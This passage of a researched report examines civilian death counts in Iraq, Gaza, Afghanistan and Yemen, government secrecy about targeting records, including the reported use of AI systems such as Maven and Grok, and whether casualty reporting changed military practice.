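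Iraq Body Count's own comparison was much more favourable to its tally. It estimated that the logs added 15,000 civilian deaths, mostly from incidents with one to three victims. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the number would be more than 33,000. Spagat and Josh Dougherty of Iraq Body Count say in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Matching War Deaths Across Lists* (2019) that Carpenter and colleagues matched the incidents very badly.

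Without victims' names, it is hard to tell whether two records describe the same death. A log entry for one man shot in Baghdad might match several press reports from the same day, or none. HRDAG's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* warns that Iraq Body Count may have listed some deaths twice and merged others that were separate. Such errors directly affect capture-recapture estimates, because halving the number of matches doubles the estimate. The finding that small incidents go unrecorded is more reliable than any estimated total, since Iraq Body Count reached it as well.

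Household surveys in Iraq disagreed even more. A 2006 survey estimated 655,000 excess deaths since the invasion. The British government responded that no comprehensive or reliable figures existed, as *Counting the dead and making the dead count* recounts. Interviewers for the later Iraq Family Health Survey could not reach 115 of their 1,086 sampling areas. The researchers filled those gaps with ratios from Iraq Body Count, according to *Iraq War mortality estimates*, so the survey was not a fully independent check on that count.

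A single survey can produce several estimates. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* uses one survey to estimate violent deaths up to June 2011. The survey's questions about household members give 200,000 deaths, or 140,000 if only deaths with certificates are counted, and its questions about siblings also give 140,000. The intervals around these estimates range from 100,000 to 270,000. Iraq Body Count's total of just over 150,000 recorded violent deaths, including fighters, falls within all three intervals, so this survey cannot show that the recorded total was wrong.

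### Civilians, weapons and software

A statistical estimate can show whether a public total is plausible for a large war, but it is much less useful for working out who the dead were. Neither Gaza study separated civilians from fighters. In the household survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 56 per cent of the violent deaths, or about 42,200. If all of them were civilians, the civilian toll was between 42,200 and 75,200, depending on how many of the 32,900 men aged 18 to 64 were fighters. Relatives may not know whether a man was a fighter, or may not want to tell an interviewer. A military's internal list of dead fighters could narrow the range, but only if it were accurate and outsiders could see it.

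Estimating who was responsible for deaths is even harder. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* reports a survey in which families attributed 72 deaths to war violence and named a responsible party for about four-fifths of them. Dividing so few deaths among the coalition, militias and criminals, and then by year, leaves most groups too small for a reliable estimate. As with incident counts, witnesses may be unable to name the air force, let alone the unit. Spagat and colleagues did not ask where people had died, so nobody can match the 393 deaths in their survey to particular strikes.

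A national survey would probably find no deaths from a short air campaign. Yemen has more than 30 million people, and outside counts of civilians killed in the 2025 US campaign range from 131 to 270. A random sample of 10,000 Yemenis would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of those killed. Capture-recapture doesn't require a random sample, but it does require separate lists with enough detail to match. In Yemen, many of the lists draw on the same Houthi health ministry, and the Pentagon learns of many incidents from the organisations whose counts it would be checking. Both problems would increase the overlap between lists and make them look more complete than they are.

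Neither method can detect the use of AI. Israel reportedly used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, but survivors cannot know whether either system recommended the strike on their home. A larger sample would make the estimate of the death toll more precise, but it would not show how the military chose its targets.

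## What secrecy withheld and what came out anyway

Governments keep most of their targeting records secret to protect intelligence sources and methods, covert programmes, agreements with allies, open investigations or suppliers' commercial secrets. Some of their contents have come out anyway, through leaks, lawsuits, a book and a short-lived change in US policy, so we can ask whether publication did any visible harm.

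### The grounds for secrecy

The main argument for protecting sources and methods is that facts that are harmless individually can be harmful together. The British Ministry of Defence made this argument in detail in *Cole v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), a First-tier Tribunal case. Chris Cole, who runs the campaign group Drone Wars UK, had requested monthly figures on the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones and Typhoon jets over Iraq and Syria in the last quarter of 2022. He asked how many missions entered each country, how many released weapons, and how many weapons of each type they used. The ministry had answered similar requests every quarter since 2015, but this time it gave him only the total number of missions and the hours flown.

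The ministry's witness, Group Captain Redican, agreed that the figures alone revealed little about the aircraft's tactics. But he said Britain was carrying out far fewer strikes than in 2016, so each was less "hidden in the noise", and Russia and Syria could combine the figures with other data to gradually work out how the crews operated. He added that the information would stay useful after the Reaper retired, because its replacement would fly in much the same way.

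Cole replied that Russia and Syria already knew the aircraft from sharing airspace with them. He also cited an email in which the ministry said it had "no evidence of prejudicial effect" from its earlier releases to him. The tribunal still dismissed his appeal. It accepted that the ministry was predicting future risk and didn't need to show past harm, and that even a low risk could justify secrecy if lives were at stake.

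Cole had used the earlier figures to find strikes missing from the ministry's public statements, and the ministry had admitted leaving them out by mistake. The tribunal thought his analysis showed what an adversary could do. By that reasoning, almost any accurate figure could be dangerous, because someone can compare it with another. The argument is much stronger for a campaign of a few strikes a month than for the war with Iran, in which US forces hit 2,000 targets in four days and any one strike would be hard to pick out of a total.

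A government cannot publish the casualties of a covert operation without acknowledging the operation, and a host country may tolerate foreign strikes only as long as nobody admits to them. British law gives information from or about the intelligence agencies and special forces an absolute exemption from disclosure, regardless of the public interest in releasing it. The ministry may decline to say whether it is relying on this exemption or the ordinary one for national security, because the answer would show whether such a body was involved. In 2018, however, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the government should not have applied the absolute exemption to all of its legal advice on a drone strike that killed two British citizens, according to Rights & Security International's *Upper tribunal rejects the UK government's blanket national security claim*. The tribunal did not order the government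 to release the advice.

Members of a coalition may agree not to reveal whose aircraft carried out a strike. Without that protection, a government that feared reprisals or a hostile parliament might restrict or withdraw its pilots, and allies might share less intelligence. This gives the United States a good reason not to name an ally, but it is a weaker reason for a country to stay silent about its own strikes. Britain told Parliament about the one civilian death it accepts, and the Netherlands eventually acknowledged its part in the Hawija strike.

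An ongoing investigation is a better reason to delay publishing evidence than to withhold it permanently. If investigators publish early, witnesses can adjust their accounts, a later prosecution may fail, and what they publish may turn out to be wrong. These reasons no longer apply once the investigation is over, but the military decides when to end it.

Suppliers of AI systems also have commercial secrets. Error rates, training data and software details could help a competitor, and a company that expected them to be published might refuse to share them even with its military customer. Officials who withhold information on these grounds still need evidence. Law360's *MoD Loses Battle To Keep Army Truck Repair Book Secret* reports that in 2026 a British tribunal found the Ministry of Defence had failed to prove that releasing old vehicle maintenance manuals would harm commercial interests.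 Targeting software is far more sensitive than a truck manual, but a product's name and the fact that a military uses it are much less sensitive than its design.

### The US report on covert strikes

For a short time, the US government published casualty figures that included covert strikes. On 1 July 2016, President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13732. Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to publish each year the number of strikes against terrorist targets "outside areas of active hostilities" and the numbers of combatants and non-combatants killed. The Director also had to review credible information from non-governmental sources, according to the White House's *Executive Order Policy on Pre and Post Strike*.

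The Director released a first set of figures the same day, according to the American Society of International Law. The government estimated that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Common Dreams' *Good and Bad US Government's Civilian Casualties Announcement* (2016) noted that the document did not make clear whether "non-combatant" meant the same as "civilian" in international law.

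The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation that tracked drone strikes, put the number of civilians killed at 380 to 801. Its minimum was more than three times the government's maximum. Nobody outside the government could tell which strikes accounted for the difference, because the Director gave a single total covering seven years, with no breakdown by country, date or agency.

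The figures included strikes that killed no civilians, which Section 1057 reports leave out, so readers could calculate a rate of one non-combatant death for every four to seven strikes. That rate may have been far too low, but others could at least dispute it.

President Donald Trump revoked Section 3 on 6 March 2019, and the Federal Register (2019) published the new order five days later. The White House's *Executive Order Revocation Reporting Requirement* cites Section 1057 in its findings, suggesting that officials considered the older report redundant. Military Times' *Trump ends some types of civilian casualty reporting* (2019) also noted that some reporting would continue. But as Human Rights First objected, Section 1057 applies only to the Pentagon, while the revoked report covered strikes by every US agency. According to Firstpost's *Donald Trump revokes Obama-era order on reporting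 civilian casualties*, government secrecy expert Steven Aftergood thought the White House wanted to stop reporting casualties caused by the CIA and was being coy about it.

A reasonable security argument supports the revocation, though it is unclear whether officials had it in mind. Once the Pentagon had to publish its own casualty figures, a reader could subtract them from the total for all agencies and get a rough figure for the CIA. But the US government does not appear to have publicly identified any harm from the 2016 figures, and an armed group could have learned very little about the next strike from a seven-year total.

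The revocation ended publication of the civilian casualty total. Section 2 of Obama's order remained in force, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2016 Executive Order 13732 of former President Barak Obama*, so agencies still had to investigate civilian casualties and consider information from outside groups.

### Airwars against the Ministry of Defence

Airwars asked the Ministry of Defence for its documents on the British strike of 26 March 2018, the only strike in the war against ISIS in which the ministry accepts that it killed a civilian. The ministry refused, citing national security, defence, international relations and personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in Britain, upheld the refusal in October 2022. In its decision notice, *Ministry of Defence* (2022), it accepted the defence and international relations grounds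 and agreed that the names of junior staff should stay secret.

Airwars appealed, but the tribunal ruled for the ministry. According to Airwars' own account, *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'*, the judges still agreed with many of the group's arguments. They found that the absence of any published procedure for assessing civilian harm had "the potential to undermine public confidence".

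The case still produced some information. At the hearing, a lawyer asked Alexander Oliver, an official in the department that oversaw the strikes, what standard of proof the military used for civilian casualties. The London Review of Books reports that he did not know. His answer helps to explain why the ministry had never published its standard. It is also hard to see how ISIS could have used the standard if the ministry had published it.

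The documents might have resolved an apparent discrepancy in official accounts of the 26 March strike. Gavin Williamson, then defence secretary, told Parliament that the RAF had been attacking three ISIS fighters. But an investigation by Airwars and The Guardian found no British strike on that day in official logs of RAF strikes that killed militants, and several Syrian groups that record civilian deaths had no evidence of one. The British government's public list, *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria*, records that a Reaper destroyed "a terrorist vehicle" in eastern Syria that day, but doesn't mention the civilian motorcyclist who died. The logs and the list are compatible if the strike killed no fighters, which would be odd, since they were supposed to be the target.

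The ministry has also withheld the full version of the independent study of its civilian harm policy, according to the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights.

### Israel's list of dead fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call and The Guardian reported on a classified database that Israeli military intelligence kept of fighters in Gaza. The database was based on documents the army had seized, according to Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%*. It named 47,653 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and, by May 2025, listed 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. The total death toll at that time was at least 53,000 (Middle East Eye, *Israeli military's own data suggests 83 percent Gaza killings are civilians*, 2025).

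If the army's list of dead fighters was complete, 17 per cent of the dead were fighters and 83 per cent were civilians. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each fighter, which would make civilians 50 to 67 per cent of the dead. Even 67 per cent would require about 17,700 dead fighters, twice as many as the army had listed.

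The 83 per cent figure is not strictly the minimum that the journalists describe, because the army may have killed fighters it never identified, including recent recruits and members of smaller groups. But the total death toll was probably too low as well. The 8,900 named fighters would be about 12 per cent of the 75,200 violent deaths in Spagat and colleagues' survey, even though the army had four more months to add names. The official ratio could be right only if the army had failed to identify most of the fighters it killed.

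The army confirmed to +972 Magazine and Local Call that the database existed. According to Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza*, it then told The Guardian that it had decided to "rephrase" its response, and sent a short statement that did not directly answer questions about the data. It also called the published figures incorrect, but it does not appear to have identified any source or operation that publication endangered. A leak of the names could have done real damage, but the journalists reported totals, and Hamas would not learn from those totals which of its members Israel believed to be alive.

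The database contains the military's own estimate of how many fighters it killed, which incident counts and surveys cannot provide. It does not show how many of the other deaths followed a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender.

### Grok in a lawsuit about air pollution

The most detailed official account of generative AI in US targeting is a sworn declaration filed in a lawsuit over gas turbines. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company powered the data centres behind its chatbot, Grok, with turbines in Mississippi that lacked the required permits. On 15 June the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). It attached the declaration in support, in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief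 digital and AI officer, described Grok's part in the Iran war.

According to the government's memorandum, Stanley said that Grok was one of only three advanced commercial models suitable for critical operations on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to six million pages of text. Stanley said that the Pentagon used Grok in Maven for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment, but he did not say what operators asked it to do.

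It is unclear how much of the bombing Stanley attributed to Grok. In the memorandum, government lawyers wrote that Grok, through Maven, "enabled" the strikes on 2,000 targets. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report on Space War, quotes him as saying that Maven enabled them and praising the efficiency that Grok made possible. Neither version shows that Grok chose the targets. It could have proposed them, summarised intelligence reports about them or drafted the paperwork, and each would create a different risk for civilians.

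In October, xAI also told an appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Having disclosed this to protect its electricity supply, xAI would struggle to argue that the same fact is a commercial secret when civilians die. The government's disclosure did not win it the dismissal it wanted. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026).

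The Justice Department posted the memorandum on its own website, so it evidently thought the contents safe to publish. American officials volunteered the number of targets, the period and the name of the model during a war, whereas in Cole's case British officials would not say how many missions entered Syria in a month. The Americans may have been more open partly because the figures supported an argument their government wanted to make. Officials who release only favourable facts can mislead the public even if every fact is true.

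Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the software, revealed older facts that officials had not announced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) summarises them. The military introduced Maven's image-recognition models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi's compound, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

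More than six years passed before the public could connect the AI detection to those deaths. By then the disclosure was unlikely to endanger the raid's sources or participants, and the Pentagon does not appear to have alleged that it caused any harm. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified. That number is needed to calculate the rate of harm from AI-assisted strikes, and after so many years it would probably be of little use to ISIS.

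### Congress and the defence secretary's travel budget

Congress can demand documents that no court would give the public, but it needs a way to make the Pentagon comply. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed, in its version of the annual defence bill, withholding 75 per cent of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over its civilian harm investigation of the Minab school strike, unredacted and with all supporting documents, according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee also wanted unedited videos of the strikes on alleged drug boats.

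The penalty was three times as large as the one in the previous year's defence legislation, which had made 25 per cent of the travel budget depend on handing over the boat videos and the orders behind the strikes. Senators were still asking for unedited videos a year later, so the smaller penalty apparently did not get them everything they wanted. Travel is a small part of the Pentagon's spending, and losing that budget would embarrass the department more than it would hinder military operations.

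The provision was still a proposal in June, and the House committee's bill had no equivalent. Negotiators could drop the penalty when they merge the two chambers' bills, before it takes effect. Just Security notes that final votes usually take place in December or January.

The Pentagon said it would not hand over the file because the investigation was still open. The same week, a reporter asked President Trump about it. "I could have a report for you tomorrow", he replied, before referring the question to Hegseth. His offhand answer is weak evidence about the state of the inquiry, but it shows the problem with keeping records secret because an investigation is open. Nobody outside the executive branch can tell whether investigators need more time or officials already have the result and are withholding it.

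If the provision became law and worked, the documents would go to the two armed services committees, not to the public. Members could find out whether Maven had listed the school as a target and what the staff saw on their screens, if investigators had kept those records. Relatives of the dead would learn only what the committees or the Pentagon chose to release.

### The kinds of fact that became public

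Some facts that officials often treat as sensitive have been public for months or years:

| Kind of fact | How it became public | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Total strikes and deaths, including covert strikes | US policy, 2016 | Countries, dates and agencies |
| Date, aircraft, general area and type of target for a single strike | Routine British publication | How the ministry assessed civilian harm |
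| Number of named fighters killed | Leak to journalists, 2025 | The names |
| AI model, software platform and number of targets over a period | US court filing, 2026 | What the model did for each target |
| An AI detection that led to a particular attack | Manson's book, 2026 | How many other attacks AI assisted |

The New York Times obtained Pentagon files through lawsuits that showed the reasoning behind individual strikes, but the files were redacted and usually came out years after the strikes.

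No government appears to have publicly shown that any of these releases harmed security, but that doesn't prove they were harmless. Officials could have proof of harm that they cannot publish without causing more, and in both British cases the tribunal heard some of the ministry's evidence in private. An adversary who learned something useful would also have no reason to announce it.

The official releases are a particularly weak test of whether disclosure is safe, because officials had already decided that those facts were safe to release. The Israeli leak is a better test, since the army had not chosen to publish the figures, but it involved only totals. None of these disclosures shows what would happen if a military published, within weeks of a strike, the intelligence its software had used and the confidence score it had assigned. An enemy might learn from those details which sensors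 had found him and how to avoid them. Publishing only the system's name and whether it had proposed the target would reveal much less.

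## Whether reporting changed military practice

Campaigners want militaries to report civilian casualties partly because they expect reporting to make militaries more careful. To test that, we can look for a change in rules or conduct after the reporting began, and for evidence of how the reporting reached the people who made the change. We also have to rule out other explanations, above all that the military was bombing less or had a new commander with different ideas. A fall in deaths is weak evidence by itself because it may only reflect fewer attacks. Casualties per strike or per firefight are a better measure of care, but few militaries publish the numbers needed to calculate them.

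### NATO's casualty tracking in Afghanistan

On 22 August 2008, coalition troops came under fire in the Afghan village of Azizabad and called in a gunship. Officials said that 30 militants and no civilians had died, then raised the civilian count to five. UN investigators found convincing evidence that about 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children. After phone footage of the bodies appeared, the military acknowledged 33 civilian deaths.

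General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), responded by creating the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people with a spreadsheet. Officials initially wanted to check allegations against their own records quickly enough to rebut the false ones. Much of the data needed for this was also useful for reducing civilian deaths, and analysts soon began to look for patterns in it. In 2011 ISAF expanded the cell into a larger Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team. Its data influenced tactical directives and pre-deployment training, according to Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*, which summarises a 2014 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

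Some of the patterns had little to do with air strikes. Between 2008 and 2010, military convoys killed or injured 199 civilians in road accidents. Troops killed or injured another 388 in "escalation of force" incidents, such as shooting at a driver who failed to stop at a checkpoint. Commanders then issued a directive on safe driving and told troops to slow approaching traffic with barriers, to give themselves time to judge whether a car was a threat. These are the clearest examples of casualty counts leading to new rules, because commanders had not fully recognised the problems before they saw the counts.

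The bigger change came on 2 July 2009, when General Stanley McChrystal, McKiernan's successor, issued a tactical directive that told leaders to limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to die. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) used the tracking cell's records to compare civilian harm before and after the directive. ISAF killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before it and 0.02 afterwards. Because these are rates per incident, a lull in combat cannot explain the fall. Insurgents continued to kill or wound about 0.15 civilians per incident, so it is also unlikely that the fighting had moved away from populated areas.

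The directive alone does not easily explain the fall, which began in late May, five weeks before McChrystal issued it and about three weeks before he took command. Felter and Shapiro's graph shows a four-week moving average, which blurs the date, but probably not by five weeks. They attribute the early fall to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties. Troops may also have been reacting to McKiernan's dismissal in early May, or to the outcry over an air strike at Granai on 4 May that killed dozens of civilians. Only five months of data precede the change, so it is hard to separate these causes. Felter had led the ISAF advisory team that promoted restraint to the troops, so he was assessing a policy he had helped to carry out.

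There is good evidence that the rules affected behaviour in combat. A US Army Ranger officer described how a platoon came under fire from a thick-walled compound and one of its men was seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. Many soldiers resented such decisions. In July 2010 McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive to stress the right to self-defence and stop subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions.

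Longer-term figures also point to fewer casualties, but the rival explanations become stronger with time:

| Period | Reported change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2010 | ISAF-caused casualties per combat incident halved | The fall began before the directive |
| Year after the directive | Casualties caused by US, NATO and Afghan forces fell 28% | No adjustment for the amount of fighting |
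| 2008 to 2012 | ISAF's share of civilian deaths fell from 39% to 9% | Insurgents were killing more people |
| 2013 | ISAF-caused casualties fell 60% | ISAF was closing bases and fighting less |
| 2014 | ISAF-caused casualties fell about 70% | ISAF was leaving |

The figures for 2008 to 2012 come from a 2016 report that Rachel Reid co-wrote for the Open Society Foundations. In its foreword, a veteran who had helped to draft the reforms names leaders' emphasis, training, and data analysis and feedback as the most important causes. The UN mission counted 2,118 civilian deaths in 2008 and 2,754 in 2012, so the shares correspond to about 830 and 250 deaths, a fall of some 70 per cent. The share therefore did not fall only because the other side killed more people. The 2008 share may, however, include deaths that Afghan government forces caused.

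ISAF announced the 60 per cent fall for 2013 in *UNAMA report released*, a statement published by DVIDS. But *Continuing Conflict Is Not Victory*, an analysis of the UN's figures for the same year, points to base closures and a reduction in ISAF's air and ground operations. By 2014, according to the Afghan news agency Pajhwok, international forces accounted for about 2 per cent of civilian casualties, while total civilian casualties rose by 22 per cent. These later falls are therefore poor evidence that ISAF was still becoming more careful.

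Afghan civilians did not become safer overall, either. The UN mission's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* counted at least 5,978 civilians killed and injured by all sides, the most since 2001. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that limits on ISAF's firepower also protected the Taliban and probably contributed to the rise in deaths. *A Target Missed*, from the German peace research institute HSFK, goes further and blames counterinsurgency itself for changing how insurgents fought, which made things worse for civilians.

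It is difficult to say how much public reporting contributed to ISAF's improvement. Oxford Research Group, a British organisation that studied casualty recording, credits advocacy based on UN data with helping to change the warring parties' conduct, but it interviewed UN staff, who had some reason to judge their own work favourably. Reporting could plausibly have had an effect because the UN mission investigated incidents separately from ISAF, and the two came to compare their results, according to Every Casualty's *Casualty recording in Afghanistan*. This gave ISAF a needed check on its own counts. Time's *Civilian Casualties on the Rise in Afghanistan* reports that ISAF's internal records showed 2,537 civilians killed by all sides over two years, while the UN and an Afghan monitoring group each counted nearly twice as many.

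ISAF's tracking did more than any other tracking to change military conduct in Afghanistan, though its detailed records were mostly for internal use. The journal Science obtained a breakdown by month, region and weapon in 2011, but ISAF and the UN mission later declined to release further data.

Commanders also had a military reason to act on reports of civilian harm. An internal study in April 2010 found that insurgents in Afghanistan attacked ISAF, the NATO-led force, more often for 14 weeks after it killed civilians. Officers used this finding to persuade sceptical troops that restraint would make them safer. The argument is weaker for Iraq. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found no similar reaction there, though Felter and Shapiro cite later work that found a modest rise in attacks for a week or two.

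### Afghanistan after 2017

The United States had less military reason for restraint once winning local support was no longer its main aim. In the war against ISIS, commanders still took precautions but argued that a quick victory would spare more civilians than a cautious campaign, according to Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019). Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress in October 2017 that he had dropped the rule that American aircraft in Afghanistan could strike the Taliban only when US or Afghan forces were close to them.

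US aircraft released 1,337 weapons in Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,362 in 2018, a more than fivefold increase. The UN mission's count of civilian deaths from air operations roughly doubled over the same period, from 250 to 536. The UN figures include strikes by the Afghan air force, so they do not give an accurate rate of deaths per American weapon. Still, because deaths rose much less than weapons released, the extra deaths seem to have come from more bombing rather than less care with each bomb.

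The UN mission published its figures throughout this period, and in 2018 the Pentagon began to publish the annual reports that Section 1057 requires. Civilian deaths still rose. They might have risen further without this reporting, but there is no sign that it led anyone to tighten the rules. Meanwhile, as commanders lost interest, the military let the people and procedures that had served McChrystal so well decline. The mitigation team shrank, a backlog of cases built up, and the coalition stopped releasing its data on civilian harm.

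### The Netherlands after Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. Official estimates put the dead at about 70. In *After the Strike* (2022), the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Utrecht University and Iraqi researchers found that at least 85 civilians had died.

Three weeks after the strike, the defence minister told parliament that, as far as anyone knew, Dutch forces had not been involved in civilian casualties. Her ministry already had indications that civilians had died. The coalition did not reveal which country had carried out each strike, so the Dutch public did not learn of their country's role until October 2019, when the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS reported it. The ministry confirmed it the following month.

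The ministry soon promised to tell parliament more about suspected civilian casualties, paid for reconstruction projects in Hawija, and began talks about its policy with Airwars, PAX and others. In 2022 it announced measures to improve how it records and reports civilian harm. In January 2025 an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that the ministry had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information, and that the Dutch had depended on American intelligence that they could not adequately check. Weeks later the ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost, so the commission had not had all the records.

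The timing strongly suggests that journalists caused these changes, since the ministry had known about the deaths for four years and told the public nothing. But most of the reforms concern what the ministry records and discloses. Dutch F-16s had stopped bombing ISIS at the end of 2018, ten months before the story broke. The Netherlands has not fought a comparable air campaign since, so nobody can yet tell whether Dutch planners would be more careful in another one.

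### The American action plan of 2022

The Pentagon received many recommendations on civilian harm before it acted. Nine studies published between 2013 and 2022 made 68 recommendations, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, cited by the DoD Inspector General (2026). Congress also passed a law in 2018 requiring a department-wide policy on civilian casualties, but by January 2020 the Pentagon had only issued a memorandum directing officials to write one.

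In late 2021 The New York Times published its investigations of air strikes in Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan. On 27 January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan, which the Pentagon released that August. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued the policy that Congress had asked for in a law passed more than five years earlier. This sequence is good evidence that the press set off the reform. But the plan took up 61 of the 68 earlier recommendations, so journalists probably had more influence on when the Pentagon acted than on what it did.

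The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Some mapped where civilians lived and which services they relied on, so that planners could foresee the effects of a strike. Others assessed reports of harm. In direct response to the confirmation bias that The Times had found in the military's files, the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals.

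These measures changed military practice, but no one knows whether they saved lives. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals for measuring the plan's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed. The low official toll for 2024, two civilians killed, is weak evidence that the plan worked, partly because eight allegations from Yemen were still unresolved when the Pentagon published it.

The plan also had some problems before anyone tried to cancel it. In February 2025 the Inspector General rated seven of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete" (an appendix gives six and five). The standard was lenient, because an objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions did, and an action counted if more than half of the responsible offices had finished it or were expected to finish by the deadline. More than a dozen offices had struggled to hire qualified staff.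 The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. A database of civilian harm was supposed to open in October 2025, but testers found it unusable.

### The cuts and the Inspector General's report

In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army also wanted to cancel the action plan and the 2023 instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision as of April 2026, but the proposals had much of their intended effect even without one. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025, and an official at another did not want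 to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

Just Security puts the remaining workforce at about a tenth of its original size. A 2024 Pentagon assessment estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon appears to have requested nothing for 2027.

The Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives and so "may not comply" with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have. Some descriptions of the finding are less cautious. In Congress, Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, that he was "in violation of the law right now", Army Times reports. Driscoll replied that the Army was reorganising the work and remained committed to it. Wes Bryant, a former head of harm assessments at the Center whom the Pentagon forced out,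 thought the Inspector General had been far too gentle, and calls the evaluation "completely whitewashed" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had replied to a draft of the Inspector General's report in December 2025. He argued that the Pentagon was obeying the law on civilian harm policy because it had designated a responsible senior official. He also argued that it was obeying the law on the Center because the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but said reviews of the Center and the policy were under way. The Inspector General rejected both legal arguments because Congress had given the official and the Center specific tasks. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US officers, disputed the criticism of the steering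 committee but, according to the Inspector General, offered no new evidence. After publication, the Pentagon's chief spokesman told Stars and Stripes that final decisions were pending and that the department "remains committed to minimizing civilian harm".

Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the Inspector General that the cuts would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The rise in acknowledged deaths from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025 is consistent with that warning but does not confirm it. The United States also fought a much more intense campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025, and the commands lost their staff gradually over the year.

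Central Command had clearly weakened its ability to examine reports of harm by moving nine of the ten people on its civilian harm team to new positions. On 14 May 2026, Admiral Cooper told senators that the Minab school strike was the only case of civilian harm he knew of in the war with Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about published reports of strikes on 22 schools and multiple hospitals. "There's no way we can corroborate that," Cooper replied. He also conceded that his command had not looked into the reports, according to Just Security. Airwars had by then recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran.

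Five days later Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking and had found that only Minab matched a US strike and US munitions. Some of the other strikes may well have been Israeli, since Israel was bombing Iran too. But a weekend is hardly enough time to interview witnesses or discover that a strike log is incomplete, though it is enough to compare the log with a list of places. The two answers show that questions in Congress can prompt a check that published reports had not. Cooper also promised an unclassified version of the Minab investigation.

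The Center was building software while it was losing staff. Its AI assistant runs on AskSage, the Army's AI platform. The 97 per cent time saving reported from the Army exercise would cut ten hours' work to 18 minutes. Several Army units have asked for access, according to The Intercept. The Center also used Maven to develop a fuller picture of the civilian environment for field commands, which one defence official called a "better layer of protection".

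Such tools might partly compensate for the missing staff, especially when commanders are approving hundreds of targets a day. But the published figure measures speed, and the Center has not published data on how often the assistant misses a clinic or a shelter. The assistant would also be of little use to a commander who does not consult it. Another official said that the Center had been "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 Yemen campaign.

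### Totals, tracking, journalism and law

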